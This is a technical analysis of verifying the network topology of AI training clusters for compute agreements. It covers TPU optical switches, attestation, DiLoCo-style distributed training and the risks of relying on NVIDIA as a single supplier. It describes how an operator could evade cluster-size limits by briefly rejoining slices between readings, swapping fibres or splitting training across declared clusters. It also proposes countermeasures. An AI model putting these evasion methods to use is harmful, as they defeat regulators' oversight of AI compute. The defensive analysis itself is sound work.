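A TPU v4 pod has 4,096 chips. According to Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023), in *TPU v4*, each rack holds a cube of 64 chips, four along each edge, joined by fixed electrical cables. Each of the cube's six faces has 16 optical links. Links from opposite faces go to the same optical switch, so one cube needs:

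6 faces × 16 links ÷ 2 = 48 optical switches

Each of the 64 cubes takes two ports on every switch, which fills 128 ports. Palomar's other eight are spares for testing and repair.

Most jobs use only part of a pod, called a slice. Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues (2024), in *Resiliency at Scale*, explain how Google creates one:

1. A user asks for a shape, such as 8 × 8 × 8 chips.
2. Borg, Google's job scheduler, chooses eight free cubes anywhere in the pod.
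3. A program called the Pod Manager gives each cube a position in the slice and works out which faces have to meet.
4. The Pod Manager compares the connections it needs with the current ones and sends the optical switches only the changes.
5. Borg starts the job on the chosen machines. A software library in the job collects each chip's information about its neighbours, builds a map and checks it against the shape the user requested.

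The mirrors move in milliseconds. The whole rearrangement takes around ten seconds, according to HackerNoon's *Gemini a family of highly capable multimodal models training infrastructure*, which reproduces part of Google's report on its Gemini models.

A verifier would find fewer witnesses here than in a GPU cluster. Links within a pod run from chip to chip, and each chip forwards packets for the others through a small built-in switch, so there is no separate packet switch to sign a list of neighbours. The chips would have to sign their own lists, and they would need keys installed at the factory because the library renumbers the chips for every job.

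Failures also change the topology, because the scheduler moves affected jobs to healthy cubes. Zu and colleagues report that 0.08% of TPU machines fail on an average day, which is nearly one a day among the 1,024 machines in a pod. According to HackerNoon's extract, Google kept a few cubes in each pod on standby while training Gemini Ultra.

An optical switch fails less often, about once every 52 days in a pod of 48, but each failure affects every cube. Each cube loses one of the 16 links on each of two opposite faces, always in the same position. The software routes traffic around the missing links, and in one test on a single cube, throughput fell to 92% of normal. A verifier should therefore expect missing links and replacement racks in honest reports.

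Google's current TPUs still use optical switches. The TPU 8t, which is built for training, comes in pods of 9,600 chips (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*). According to ServeTheHome's report on Google's talk at Hot Chips 2026, such a pod can be divided into slices of any size or shape, and spare parts replace chips that fail.

The TPU 8i system, which is for running trained models, has 36 groups of 32 chips. Copper cables connect the chips within each group, and optical switches connect the groups. The total is 1,152 chips, the same as in the example cluster. Gupta and Mugazambi list at most 1,024 of the TPU 8i chips as active, so a verifier would have to count the other 128 or see evidence that they were idle.

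Google's new Virgo network connects pods to one another through two layers of ordinary packet switches, and can link more than 134,000 TPU 8t chips. Those switches could sign lists of their neighbours, as Ethernet switches might, so a verifier would need one method inside a pod and another between pods.

### Adoption outside Google

Most of the evidence for wider use comes from companies that sell the equipment. In July 2025, the Open Compute Project, through which companies share data centre hardware designs, started a group on optical circuit switching. iPronics and Lumentum lead it, and its members include Google and Microsoft, according to Converge Digest's *OCP Launches Optical Circuit Switching Subproject* (2025). StorageNewsletter's *Marvell and Lumentum Demonstrated Optical Circuit Switching for Next-generation AI Scale-up Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the two companies demonstrated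 a rack-level system for scale-up networks in March 2026. Molex sells a switch with up to 544 ports on each side and plans one with more than 1,000, according to its *Optical Circuit Switch*.

Suppliers argue that packet switches have too few ports and too little bandwidth for growing clusters, which then need too many switches, cables and optical modules. Lumentum (2026) makes this case in slides for a United Nations telecoms workshop. Marvell's *Optical Circuit Switching for Scaling AI* quotes a forecast of more than $3.5 billion in revenue by 2029, over twice the 2025 figure.

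Large-scale use is harder to find. In April 2026, heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* said that probably only Google had so far joined more than 1,000 chips through optical switches. Customers seem interested. Corespan Systems, which sells reconfigurable data centre hardware, says several customers asked it to support Lumentum's switch.

A GPU operator could replace its spine switches with optical switches, as Google has done in its general data centre network. In the example cluster, the 1,152 leaf ports that now connect to spines would instead form 576 direct links between leaves. The number of packet switches that could sign would fall from 24 to 16, but both ends of every link would still have a witness.

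An optical switch between the network cards and the leaves would be more troubling. If each link needed only one port, a switch of the size Molex sells could connect the 216 card links from three racks and move them between their declared leaves and a hidden network. If the links were on their declared leaves at each reading, the cards and the leaves would sign matching records.

### A statement that lasts five minutes

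Suppose a regulator limits an operator to 512 connected chips per training run, and the operator declares two separate TPU v4 slices of that size. Suppose also that each chip can sign a list of its neighbours, a feature absent from Google's published descriptions.

| Time | State of the optical links | What the verifier receives |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Two slices of 8 × 8 × 8 chips | Signed lists showing two groups of 512 |
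| 09:05 | The operator joins the slices into one of 8 × 8 × 16 | Nothing |
| 09:55 | The operator separates them again | Nothing |
| 10:00 | Two slices of 8 × 8 × 8 chips | The same lists as at 09:00 |

Every signature is valid and every list is accurate, but the operator had 1,024 connected chips for 50 minutes of the hour. The operator would lose some time saving and reloading the job at each change.

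The change is small. Each slice consists of eight cubes in four columns of two, and optical links close each column into a ring. To join the slices end to end, the operator opens each ring and connects it to the matching ring in the other slice:

4 pairs of rings × 2 connections between cubes × 16 links = 128 links

The two slices have 768 optical links in total, so the operator moves only a sixth of them. Sixteen of the 48 optical switches change eight connections each, and the other 32 change none. The moved links can carry 6.4 terabytes per second in each direction between the halves, at the 50 gigabytes per second per link that Zu and colleagues give.

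Port counting, the best argument against hidden links in a packet-switched cluster, would not help here because the 16 cubes use all 1,536 of their optical ports both before and after 09:05. Jouppi and colleagues describe the isolation between slices as "air gapped", but this is accurate only until the next command moves the mirrors.

Frequent changes would not look suspicious either. Zu and colleagues report "many tens of thousands" of connection changes per pod per day. If the figure is 50,000, each of the pod's 3,072 optical links is connected to a new endpoint about 16 times a day on average. A verifier that read the topology once a day would miss almost all of the configurations.

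### Keeping up with the changes

One remedy is to send nonces at random times. In the example, a single random challenge would have a five-in-six chance of arriving while the slices were joined. The verifier would not have to challenge every chip, because 256 of the 1,024 have a new neighbour after 09:05. A random sample of 16 chips would have about a 99% chance of including at least one of those 256.

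An operator that cheated for one hour a day would be harder to catch. With 24 random challenges a day, it would avoid detection on 36% of days, but its chance of avoiding detection for a whole week would be less than 0.1%.

As with packet switches, the operator could undo the change before passing on the challenge. A deadline of a few seconds might not prevent this, since the mirrors need only milliseconds to move. Each link record would show the time of the last change but not how many changes came before it. The chips' firmware should therefore also count link changes and include the count in every statement, so that undoing a change would raise the count.

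The verifier can tell from a count that something changed, but not what. To identify the change, it needs change-triggered statements, in which a chip signs a new link record whenever one of its links comes up with a different neighbour. At 50,000 changes a day, the chips would send 100,000 records, or about 10 megabytes at 100 bytes each.

The operator could block the statements from 09:05 and 09:55. Each statement should therefore contain a serial number and a hash of the previous one, so that the verifier would find the gap at its next regular reading and could demand the missing records. It could still learn about the joined slices up to an hour late. Preventing the change would require each chip to keep a new link disabled until the verifier had acknowledged the record, but then a fault in the connection to the verifier could stop training.

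Future systems may change too often for a verifier to usefully examine a record of every change, for example if links moved many times a second. *Lightwave Fabrics* (Liu, Urata and colleagues, 2023) suggests that rearranging a slice during training, to suit each phase of the computation, could improve performance. *Photonic Rails in ML Datacenters* (2025) also considers reconfiguring a network during a job, whereas the usual practice is to do so before the job begins.

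Another source is a signed log of the commands that move the mirrors. An entry might read "09:05:02, Z-axis switch 7, north port 12 to south port 31". The verifier would start from a known set of connections and replay the log to find the configuration at any moment. The joining at 09:05 would appear as 128 entries from 16 switches, and the verifier would not need to collect anything from the chips.

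The Pod Manager could sign such a log, since it already keeps a copy of the current connections, but it runs on the operator's servers and has only the commands it sent. Each optical switch could instead sign a record of what it did. Palomar's cameras might allow a better log, because the switch could compare the mirrors' observed positions with its table and sign the connections they actually made. The log would also have to record restarts and repairs. For example, Palomar's mirrors lose their positions when a technician replaces the boards that drive them.

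The verifier could avoid tracking changes if attested software in the switches blocked forbidden ones. To enforce the 512-chip limit, the parties could assign the pod's 64 cubes to eight fixed groups of eight. Each optical switch would store a table listing each port's group and reject any command that joined two groups. A switch could apply this rule without information from the other 47. The verifier would need to confirm only the table's hash, the software that enforced the rule, and the cabling.

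This would remove much of the benefit Google bought the switches for, since a group could not replace a failed cube with a healthy one from elsewhere. A 512-chip group depends on 128 machines. If each were available 99.9% of the time and failed independently, all 128 would be working only 88% of the time. With a ninth cube in each group as a spare, at least eight cubes would be working about 99% of the time, but the real limit would then be 576 chips.

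Neither the log nor the limit covers traffic that leaves the pod through packet switches. Two slices with no optical links between them can still train together over the data centre network, as Google's pods did for Gemini Ultra. Liu and colleagues put the bandwidth inside a TPU v4 pod at 50 to 100 times that of the data centre network, so a limit on optical links would slow a large run but not prevent it.

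### Whether the optical controller can be a root of trust

The processor inside an optical switch is an ordinary computer. Palomar runs Linux with the same base software as Google's packet switches, and Molex's operating system is based on SONiC. Makers could therefore fit a TPM or their own security chip and measure the software at start-up, as they do for packet switches. If those measurements covered the mirror-control program, a verifier could have reasonable confidence in a signed port map.

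However, a port map does not show which chips are at the far ends of the fibres. An entry that joins north port 12 to south port 31 shows only that light can pass between those ports. Palomar's cameras monitor the mirrors and do not read the data. Google is developing a 300-port switch that also monitors the quality of each link, which might show that a fibre was live but would not identify the sender.

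The operator could exploit this by swapping fibres at the switch. Technicians would have to move 128 plugs to join the two slices in the example, and the port map would not change. An optical controller can contain a root of trust for its own software and settings, but not for the topology. In Google's system, the missing information is in a database, maintained by the operator, that records which cube's cable goes to which port.

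A port map is still useful alongside signed records from the chips. If a chip's record shows a new neighbour but no optical switch logged a change, somebody has moved a fibre or one of the records is false.

The verifier could also use the mirrors to check the cabling. Between jobs, it would pick two connections at random, ask the operator to exchange their south ports, and check whether the right four chips reported new neighbours. An operator that had swapped fibres would have to predict which chips should respond and forge their signatures. Routine changes would provide the same evidence without a special test. Google already runs a similar "cable audit" for its own purposes after each rearrangement of its data centre network, to check that packets get through.

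An attested port map would also expose undeclared equipment connected to the switch. If the map showed 800 connections and the chips could account for only 768, the verifier would know where to look for the other 32. The map would not show a fibre that bypassed the switch to connect two cubes. Only the chips could reveal that link, and they would have to account for all 96 optical links on each cube.

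## Which connections each witness can see

Each witness covers only part of a cluster, so a verifier has to combine reports from several. The table compares what each could report about six kinds of connection, assuming that every witness reports accurately and that the operator does not block its reports. "Main fabric" means the scale-out network, which the table assumes is InfiniBand for the subnet manager and Ethernet for the Ethernet controller.

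| Connection | Subnet manager | NVLink switch | Ethernet controller | NIC or DPU | Optical controller | Accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU to GPU within a rack | Not seen: its map ends at the network cards | Seen: every link ends at a switch port | Not seen: NVLink is not Ethernet | Not seen: the traffic bypasses the card | Not seen: the links are electrical | Partly seen: its own links only |
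| Rack to rack on the main fabric | Seen: it discovers every link in its subnet | Not seen: its ports lead only to GPUs in the rack | Seen: switches report neighbours and live ports | Partly seen: its own cable and the addresses it contacts | Partly seen: joined fibres, not the devices on them | Not seen: a separate card carries the traffic |
| Front-end and storage networks | Partly seen: only parts in its own subnet | Not seen: they do not use NVLink | Partly seen: only switches the operator has added | Partly seen: its own cable | Partly seen: only fibres that pass through it | Not seen: a separate card carries the traffic |
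| Direct cables between devices | Not seen: it explores onward only from switches | Not seen: the cable bypasses it | Not seen: the cable bypasses its switches | Partly seen: its own port | Not seen: the cable bypasses it | Partly seen: only cables plugged into it |
| A second, separate fabric | Not seen: it maps one subnet | Not seen: it has no link to that fabric | Not seen: that fabric's switches do not report to it | Partly seen: only if the card is attached to it | Partly seen: only if both fabrics share the optical switch | Not seen: a separate card carries the traffic |
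| Wide-area links between sites | Not seen: its map stops at the edge of the subnet | Not seen: its ports lead only to GPUs in the rack | Partly seen: the port that leads out, not the far end | Partly seen: remote addresses, unless another machine relays the data | Partly seen: only fibres that pass through it | Not seen: a separate card carries the traffic |

Connections within a rack and connections across the main fabric each have at least one witness that sees every link, but none of the other four kinds of connection has a witness that sees all of its links.

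The accelerator column describes NVIDIA's GPUs. Accelerators with their own network ports, such as Google's TPUs, could report more of the links between racks.

### Equipment attached to no attested switch

If every switch in the example cluster passes its checks and all the link records match, the verifier knows that the declared links exist. Because every port is accounted for, the verifier also knows that the switches have no unexplained connections.

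The verifier still cannot detect equipment that connects to none of those switches. Four more racks in the next room, with their own switches, would not change any signed record. The records would also omit a second network card in a declared server unless the verifier knew to ask for its report. Even for declared cards, the evidence extends only to the card, since nothing yet binds a switch port to a particular GPU.

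*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the search for undeclared computing into accounting for how operators use known data centres and checking that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips. Topology evidence helps only with known data centres, because a verifier cannot send a nonce to a site it does not know about.

### Gradients that cross a declared boundary

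A topology can also mislead when every link record is true and the operator has declared every device. For example, two clusters declared as separate may be training the same model.

O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few devices could carry averaged gradients between such clusters. Large training runs can use data parallelism, in which each cluster holds a full copy of the model and processes different data. The GPUs in a cluster first average their own gradients into one set of numbers about as large as the model, whether there are 500 GPUs or 50,000. Only that set has to pass between clusters, so a few devices are enough.

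O'Gara and colleagues considered chips that refuse to communicate outside an approved group, so the operator would have to tamper with some of them to get around the restriction. A topology statement is a weaker barrier because it records links without blocking traffic. If two clusters both have a legitimate, declared connection to the same storage network, the link records would be identical whether the clusters exchanged ordinary files or gradients over it.

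They also consider data that leaves a GPU through the server's main processor instead of a chip-to-chip link. They expect this route to slow training and suggest that longer delays on the PCIe connection could discourage its use further. The longer delays would work only if training were sensitive to them, and newer training methods tolerate a great deal of delay.

### What low-bandwidth training changes

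The best known of these methods is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, explain how it works:

1. M clusters start with the same model weights, θ.
2. Each cluster trains alone for H steps on its own share of the data and ends with weights θₘ.
3. Each cluster calculates how far its weights have moved, Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
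4. The clusters average these differences and use the result to update the shared weights for the next round.

This reduces total traffic by a factor of H compared with exchanging gradients at every step. The Google researchers go further by splitting the model into 24 fragments and exchanging one at each step to spread out the traffic. Each cluster also keeps training when another is slow or fails.

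*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), an announcement of the same work, describes a simulation with eight data centres in which conventional training needed 198 gigabits per second of bandwidth and the new method needed 0.84. A single leaf switch port in the example cluster has nearly a thousand times the capacity that the new method needed.

Google also ran a real test between sites, and two other groups have trained models over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run open to anyone with suitable hardware. *Agora* (2026) describes Pluralis-8B, which contributors trained in 40 days.

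| Run | Parameters | Who took part | Connection | What fabric witnesses could report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's test | 12 billion | Eight groups of chips in four US regions | 2 to 5 gigabits per second | Eight separate clusters, each exchanging data with machines that have no accelerators |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Participants with at least eight B200 GPUs each | Ordinary internet links | Separate servers, each exchanging files with a cloud storage service |
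| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer GPUs | Internet | Almost nothing, because home computers have no attested switches |

In the first two designs, the groups normally exchange updates through an intermediary. Google's method uses a central program running on ordinary processors, and Covenant-72B's participants upload their updates to cloud storage. A network card's list of remote addresses would therefore contain the intermediary but not the other participants.

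The updates can also be small. Covenant-72B's participants trained for 30 steps between exchanges, then sent only 64 of every 4,096 values, at 14 bits each. For 72 billion parameters, each update comes to about 2 gigabytes, which an 800-gigabit-per-second port could send in about 0.02 seconds.

This weakens any rule that uses bandwidth to decide what counts as one cluster. For example, the networking threshold in the revoked Executive Order 14110 was at least 20 times the speed of the links in Google's test. Operators who want lighter scrutiny because their clusters have little external bandwidth would have to show a figure much lower than that threshold.

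It is less certain how far these results extend to the largest models. Douillard and colleagues matched conventional training on text and vision tests with models of up to 9 billion parameters. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as much text. But Covenant-72B did worse on a test of common sense, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) cautions that researchers have mostly compared how well the trained models predict text, and know less about how the models perform after further training.

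Splitting the work may also waste some computing power. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites earlier research in which going from one group to eight had the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. The loss grows with the number of groups, so it matters less to an operator with two or three large clusters than to a volunteer network with thousands of members.

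Epoch AI found that the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than the leading models. Covenant-72B, whose results came out later, took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations to train, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is within the range Epoch AI gave for earlier internet runs. Compute for internet runs has grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models, but Epoch AI does not expect internet runs to catch up this decade.

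That is reassuring about volunteer networks but much less so about a large AI company. Epoch AI expects bandwidth to remain manageable but doubts whether scattered participants can gather enough chips, and an operator that declares its GPUs as several separate clusters already has them.

Large companies also have ordinary reasons to train across sites. The web page *multicluster training* quotes Mark Russinovich of Microsoft calling this "inevitable" at sufficient scale. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a 10-gigawatt run could be spread over a dozen sites and thousands of kilometres, although Epoch AI expects companies to build multi-gigawatt data centres first. A complete topology of one site could therefore cover only a small part of the system that trained a model.

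A verified topology can therefore limit how many accelerators work as one tightly connected machine, but not how many contribute to one model. A regulator that wants to limit training runs would have to add up an operator's clusters or check the work itself, for example through compute accounting. O'Gara and colleagues expected decentralised training to cause more trouble for cluster size limits and workload reporting than for location checks and chip licensing.

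### Evidence that narrows the gaps

Other kinds of evidence do not depend on a switch being attached to the right cable:

- Purchase records can expose accelerators that are attached to no attested switch, because a verifier can compare the number sold to the operator with the number that sign reports.
- Power and cooling capacity limits how much equipment a second fabric could contain, and four undeclared racks beside 12 declared ones would raise the power drawn by the racks by about a third.
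- Site inspection can find direct cables and extra network cards, which are visible to a person even when no attested device reports them.
- Traffic volume at the uplink, where a site connects to the outside, can show whether front-end, storage or wide-area links carry more data than the declared work needs.

Purchase records, power readings and inspections are good for finding hidden equipment, but they would not reveal that two declared clusters were training one model, because the equipment would be in the right place and drawing the expected power. Only the uplink traffic provides direct evidence of joint training, and low-bandwidth training makes that evidence weaker.

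At 2 gigabits per second, the slowest speed in Google's test, a site would still send about 22 terabytes a day. All the text used to train Covenant-72B would take between 4 and 5 terabytes, at roughly four bytes per token. A steady exchange at that speed would therefore stand out at a site that only trained on text. It would be much harder to notice at a site that also served millions of users or loaded large amounts of video.

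The meter has to cover every connection out of the site, and the operator must not control it. Monitoring devices supplied by the verifier could meet the second condition, but, like a switch, they would miss traffic on an overlooked fibre that bypasses them.

Scattered sites also make hidden equipment harder to find. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that regulators have been able to rely on large data centres because these are easy to detect and belong to a few companies. If an operator spread the same chips over many smaller buildings, each building would draw less power and attract less attention, and inspectors would have more places to visit.

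## One supplier for the accelerators, the fabric and the verification service

Comparing several witnesses protects a verifier only if they do not all fail for the same reason. In the example cluster, the GPUs, NVLink switches, InfiniBand switches and network cards all come from NVIDIA. NVIDIA also certifies their keys, publishes the hashes used to check their reports, and runs an online service that does the checking.

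### What NVIDIA controls in one cluster

| Part | NVIDIA's role | What a verifier depends on NVIDIA for |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | Designs the chip and writes its firmware | Honest lists of NVLink neighbours |
| NVLink switches and fabric manager | Designs and writes both | Port states and partitions |
| InfiniBand switches and UFM | Designs and writes both | Both ends of all 1,152 links between leaves and spines |
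| Network cards and DPUs | Designs the chips and writes their firmware | The server end of all 1,152 links to leaves |
| Certificate authority | Vouches for each device's key | Telling genuine devices from fakes |
| Reference values | Publishes the expected hashes | Knowing which firmware is genuine |
| Attestation service | Checks GPU reports and signs the result | The verdict, if the verifier uses the service |

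If every device that can sign did so, the cluster would have 3,768 signers: 1,152 GPUs, 1,152 network cards, two roots of trust on each of 288 DPUs, six signers on each of 144 NVLink switch trays, and a TPM in each of the 24 InfiniBand switches. According to NVIDIA, every identity key on an NVLink switch tray has a certificate chain that ends at an NVIDIA certificate authority, including the TPM's key, even though the TPM follows a public standard.

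A company that runs a certificate authority can certify devices that don't exist. If NVIDIA, or a thief with its signing key, certified a key that was not inside any chip, the key's holder could invent a leaf switch and sign any links it chose. Factory certificates normally rule this out.

NVIDIA also decides when a certificate stops being valid. In the sample results that Intel (2026) publishes for its own attestation service, the GPU certificates expire in the year 9999, so in practice a stolen key stays valid until NVIDIA revokes it. A verifier has to ask NVIDIA whether it has revoked a certificate, and the request has to identify that certificate, so NVIDIA could learn which GPUs an inspector was checking and when.

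Intel's service shows how hard it is to get a second opinion:

1. The customer's software collects signed evidence from an Intel processor and the NVIDIA GPUs attached to it, and sends both to Intel.
2. Intel checks the processor's evidence itself.
3. It forwards the GPU evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service.
4. NVIDIA compares the evidence with its own reference values and returns a signed result.
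5. Intel checks NVIDIA's signature and copies the result into a token that Intel signs.

Only NVIDIA examined the GPUs, though someone who received the token might think that two companies had. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token. Intel can also run the GPU check locally, but the local program still gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. One request covers at most eight GPUs, so the example cluster would need 144 requests.

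The security company CENSUS raised similar concerns after testing a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and H100 GPUs. Its *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes firmware at the base of the system that outsiders cannot verify, and signing methods that concentrate trust in the vendors. The problem extends beyond NVIDIA, since Intel could certify a replacement signing key for one of its processors and the certificate chain would still be valid. CENSUS therefore advises customers to check the measurements themselves and not rely only on a verification service's verdict.

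### NVIDIA's networking sales

NVIDIA entered the InfiniBand business in 2020 by buying Mellanox, an Israeli networking company, for about $7 billion. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, NVIDIA's revenue was $215.9 billion (NVIDIA, 2026). Networking accounted for $31 billion of that, or 14%, up 143% from the year before, according to *Nvidia's Mellanox deal lifts networking sales 143%, boosts AI lead*, a brief Inshorts news digest.

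Growth then sped up. In the quarter to 26 April 2026, NVIDIA sold $14.8 billion of data centre networking equipment, three times as much as a year earlier and nearly half its total for the previous fiscal year (NVIDIA, 2026). Sales of data centre computing equipment grew 77% over the same period, to $60.4 billion.

NVIDIA has since begun reporting data centre sales by type of customer. Its results published in August (NVIDIA, 2026) give $89.0 billion for data centres, with no separate networking figure. For the quarter to 25 October, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports data centre sales of $107.6 billion, of which $60.1 billion came from the largest cloud and internet companies.

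These are one company's sales, not market shares, and the networking total combines NVLink, InfiniBand and Ethernet products, so it does not show how many clusters use each technology. An operator that uses Ethernet may also still buy from NVIDIA, as xAI's Colossus runs on Ethernet with NVIDIA's switches and cards. NVIDIA now offers its newest Ethernet switches, Spectrum-6, on the same platform as its Vera Rubin GPUs.

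Google and Amazon can avoid this dependence by designing their own accelerators, but then they vouch for their own equipment, as AWS does with its Nitro cards.

### What a shared cause does to two witnesses

Suppose that each of two witnesses fails 5% of the time, meaning that it signs a false link record that the verifier accepts. If the failures are independent, both witnesses fail together 0.25% of the time:

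0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

Now suppose that 2 of each witness's 5 percentage points come from a shared cause, such as a flaw in firmware that both run. Whenever the shared cause occurs, both fail. The rest of the time they fail independently. If p is each witness's failure rate and c is the shared part, the chance that both fail is:

c + (p − c)² ÷ (1 − c) = 0.02 + 0.03² ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.021

The result is about 2.1%, more than eight times the independent figure. Adding witnesses with the same shared cause hardly helps:

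| Number of witnesses | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a 2-point shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 2.0% |

A verifier would gain more by reducing the shared cause of failure than by adding a third witness. If the shared part of the failure rate fell from 2 percentage points to 0.5, two witnesses would fail together about 0.7% of the time.

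Nobody has measured these rates for switches or GPUs, so the numbers are illustrative. They probably understate the risk from shared causes, because they treat failures as chance events, while an operator who wants to cheat will look for a flaw that falsifies the reports from both ends of a link at once.

The witnesses in the example cluster share at least three causes:

- One signing authority. Whoever obtained NVIDIA's signing keys could certify fake GPUs, cards and switches.
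- Common firmware and software. All 24 InfiniBand switches run the same operating system, and the NVLink switch trays run a version of it too.
- One government's legal reach. NVIDIA is a US company, so an American law or court order could apply to every product it makes.

The third cause is hard to quantify, but a state that distrusts the supplier will have some estimate of it. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that NVIDIA, under orders from Washington, would make all its devices sign false reports, and that each device otherwise fails independently 5% of the time. One NVIDIA witness would then fail 33.5% of the time, and two would fail together 30.2% of the time. Adding more NVIDIA witnesses could not lower this below 30%. If the second witness came from an independent maker and also failed 5% of the time, the two would fail together only 1.7% of the time.

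How much this matters depends on who is checking whom. China would worry most when inspecting an American company's cluster, because the supplier and the operator would answer to the same government. The United States would have less reason to suspect NVIDIA when inspecting a Chinese cluster. A US regulator checking a US company might not worry about legal reach, but the other two causes would still apply.

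### What a regulator gains from one supplier

A single supplier also makes verification simpler. NVIDIA's switch trays and network cards use the same protocol for signed reports, and NVIDIA publishes reference values for both in the same file format. A verifier would avoid most of the extra work of verifying a mixed Ethernet cluster.

New features would also be easier to obtain. Signed topology statements need firmware changes in GPUs, cards and switches, and in this cluster one company could make all the changes. In a mixed cluster, competitors would have to agree first, and each could wait for the others.

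A single supplier also makes responsibility clearer. If the records from the two ends of a link conflict and one company made both ends, that company has to explain the fault. NVIDIA would risk a lot by lying, because a customer who caught it signing one false report would have reason to doubt all the others. That risk discourages widespread dishonesty, but it is a much weaker deterrent to a lie confined to a few clusters, which other customers would never see.

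For a regulator that can legally compel NVIDIA to cooperate, these advantages probably outweigh the risk. They matter much less in an agreement between rival states, as two disputes between China and NVIDIA suggest.

### China's questions about the H20

NVIDIA designed the H20 GPU for sale in China, reducing its performance to meet US export rules. In 2025 the US government began requiring licences for it anyway. NVIDIA took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and by October it had earned only about $50 million from H20 sales under the licences granted, according to a summary of its quarterly filing by Game Industry Library (2025).

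On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain possible "backdoor" risks in the H20 and to submit supporting documents. The regulator mentioned calls by US lawmakers for advanced chips to include location tracking. NVIDIA replied that its chips have no backdoors for remote access or control. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a post that chips should have neither backdoors nor kill switches, because attackers could exploit them.

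Attestation could not have shown whether the H20 had a backdoor. A signed report from an H20 can show that the chip runs the firmware NVIDIA released. If NVIDIA had put a backdoor in that firmware, the firmware's hash would still match the reference value, because NVIDIA publishes both the firmware and the value. A backdoor in the circuits would not change the hash. To rule out a backdoor, China's regulator would have needed the source code, the chip design and a way to check that the chips matched them.

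A Chinese inspector who doubted NVIDIA's answer about the H20 would also have little reason to accept a neighbour list from an NVIDIA GPU in an American data centre as evidence of topology, even if a list from an NVIDIA switch matched it.

China may also have fewer NVIDIA devices to inspect in future. In its August 2026 forecast, NVIDIA assumed no revenue from data centre computing products in China. An agreement between China and the United States would therefore need a way to attest Chinese accelerators, which American inspectors would distrust for similar reasons.

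### The Mellanox case

The second dispute concerns the network. NVIDIA needed approval from China's market regulator to buy Mellanox, and the regulator gave it in April 2020 on seven conditions, two of which it kept secret. Published conditions require NVIDIA to keep supplying Chinese customers on non-discriminatory terms and to keep its products compatible with those of competitors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia agreed not to move key tech to US*, a Reuters report from December 2026. Engadget's *Chinese regulators are investigating NVIDIA for potential antitrust violations* (2024) describes another condition, which requires NVIDIA to give rivals information about new Mellanox products within 90 days of NVIDIA receiving them.

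The regulator opened an investigation in December 2024. On 15 September 2025 it preliminarily found that NVIDIA had broken China's antitrust law and the terms of the approval. Miller Shah's *Nvidia Antitrust Violation Finding In China Signals Rising Global Enforcement Risks* (2025), a note by an American law firm, points out that the regulator did not specify which condition NVIDIA had breached. Penalties can reach 10% of the company's previous-year sales in China.

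In its regulatory filings, NVIDIA links the findings to American export rules, which it obeyed by selling Chinese customers weaker products. If so, Chinese and American rules conflicted, and the company could not fully comply with both.

In early December 2026 the case was still open, and the regulator had not announced its final findings. Since April, NVIDIA had been able to apply to have the conditions lifted, but they remain binding until the regulator lifts them.

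On 2 December, John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, said NVIDIA's general counsel had told Congress behind closed doors that the company won approval partly by agreeing not to move critical technology to the United States. Moolenaar did not identify the technology or say whether the promise still applied, and NVIDIA declined to comment. The Jerusalem Post reports that Reuters could not establish whether the promise was one of the two secret conditions.

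The case is not about attestation, but it casts doubt on the assumption that only Washington can influence NVIDIA. The company also has obligations to Beijing, and an outside verifier cannot read all of them. A verifier on either side therefore has reason to want at least one witness that NVIDIA does not supply.

### Changes to the equipment

An inspector could reduce the dependence on NVIDIA's certificate authority by installing the verifier's own certificates in the spare slots on the network cards. The inspector could confirm on site that a card was present and load a certificate for its key. Someone with a key stolen from NVIDIA could not then invent cards, because the verifier would accept only cards its inspector had seen. But the signing key and the firmware that uses it would still be NVIDIA's, and each of the 35 or so cards replaced in a year would need another visit.

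Open root-of-trust designs such as Caliptra would let rival states review the circuits, but both states would still need to know that a given chip matches the published design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists this as an unsolved problem, which would require a tool that compares a scan of the finished chip with its design files. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites a 2026 survey which concluded that no single method of checking chips is sufficient against a highly capable adversary. An attacker can alter a circuit during manufacturing or swap a chip inside its package, and an update after installation can't fix either.

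If firmware is reproducible, a verifier can calculate the reference value itself, as with OpenSM. CENSUS tried this on its test machine's software by building an Ubuntu system image, predicting the measurements and comparing them with those in the signed report. One register matched. Google's tool could reproduce the measurement of the virtual machine's firmware, although part of the firmware's source is closed. CENSUS did not calculate another register in advance because its value varies less predictably.

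That test covered software on the processor's side. Most of the relevant firmware in NVIDIA's GPUs is closed, so a verifier cannot check a list of NVLink neighbours in the same way. NVIDIA could change this without publishing its code by letting inspectors from several countries read and build it in a controlled room and each take home the resulting hash. A backdoor would then have to be subtle enough that none of them noticed it.

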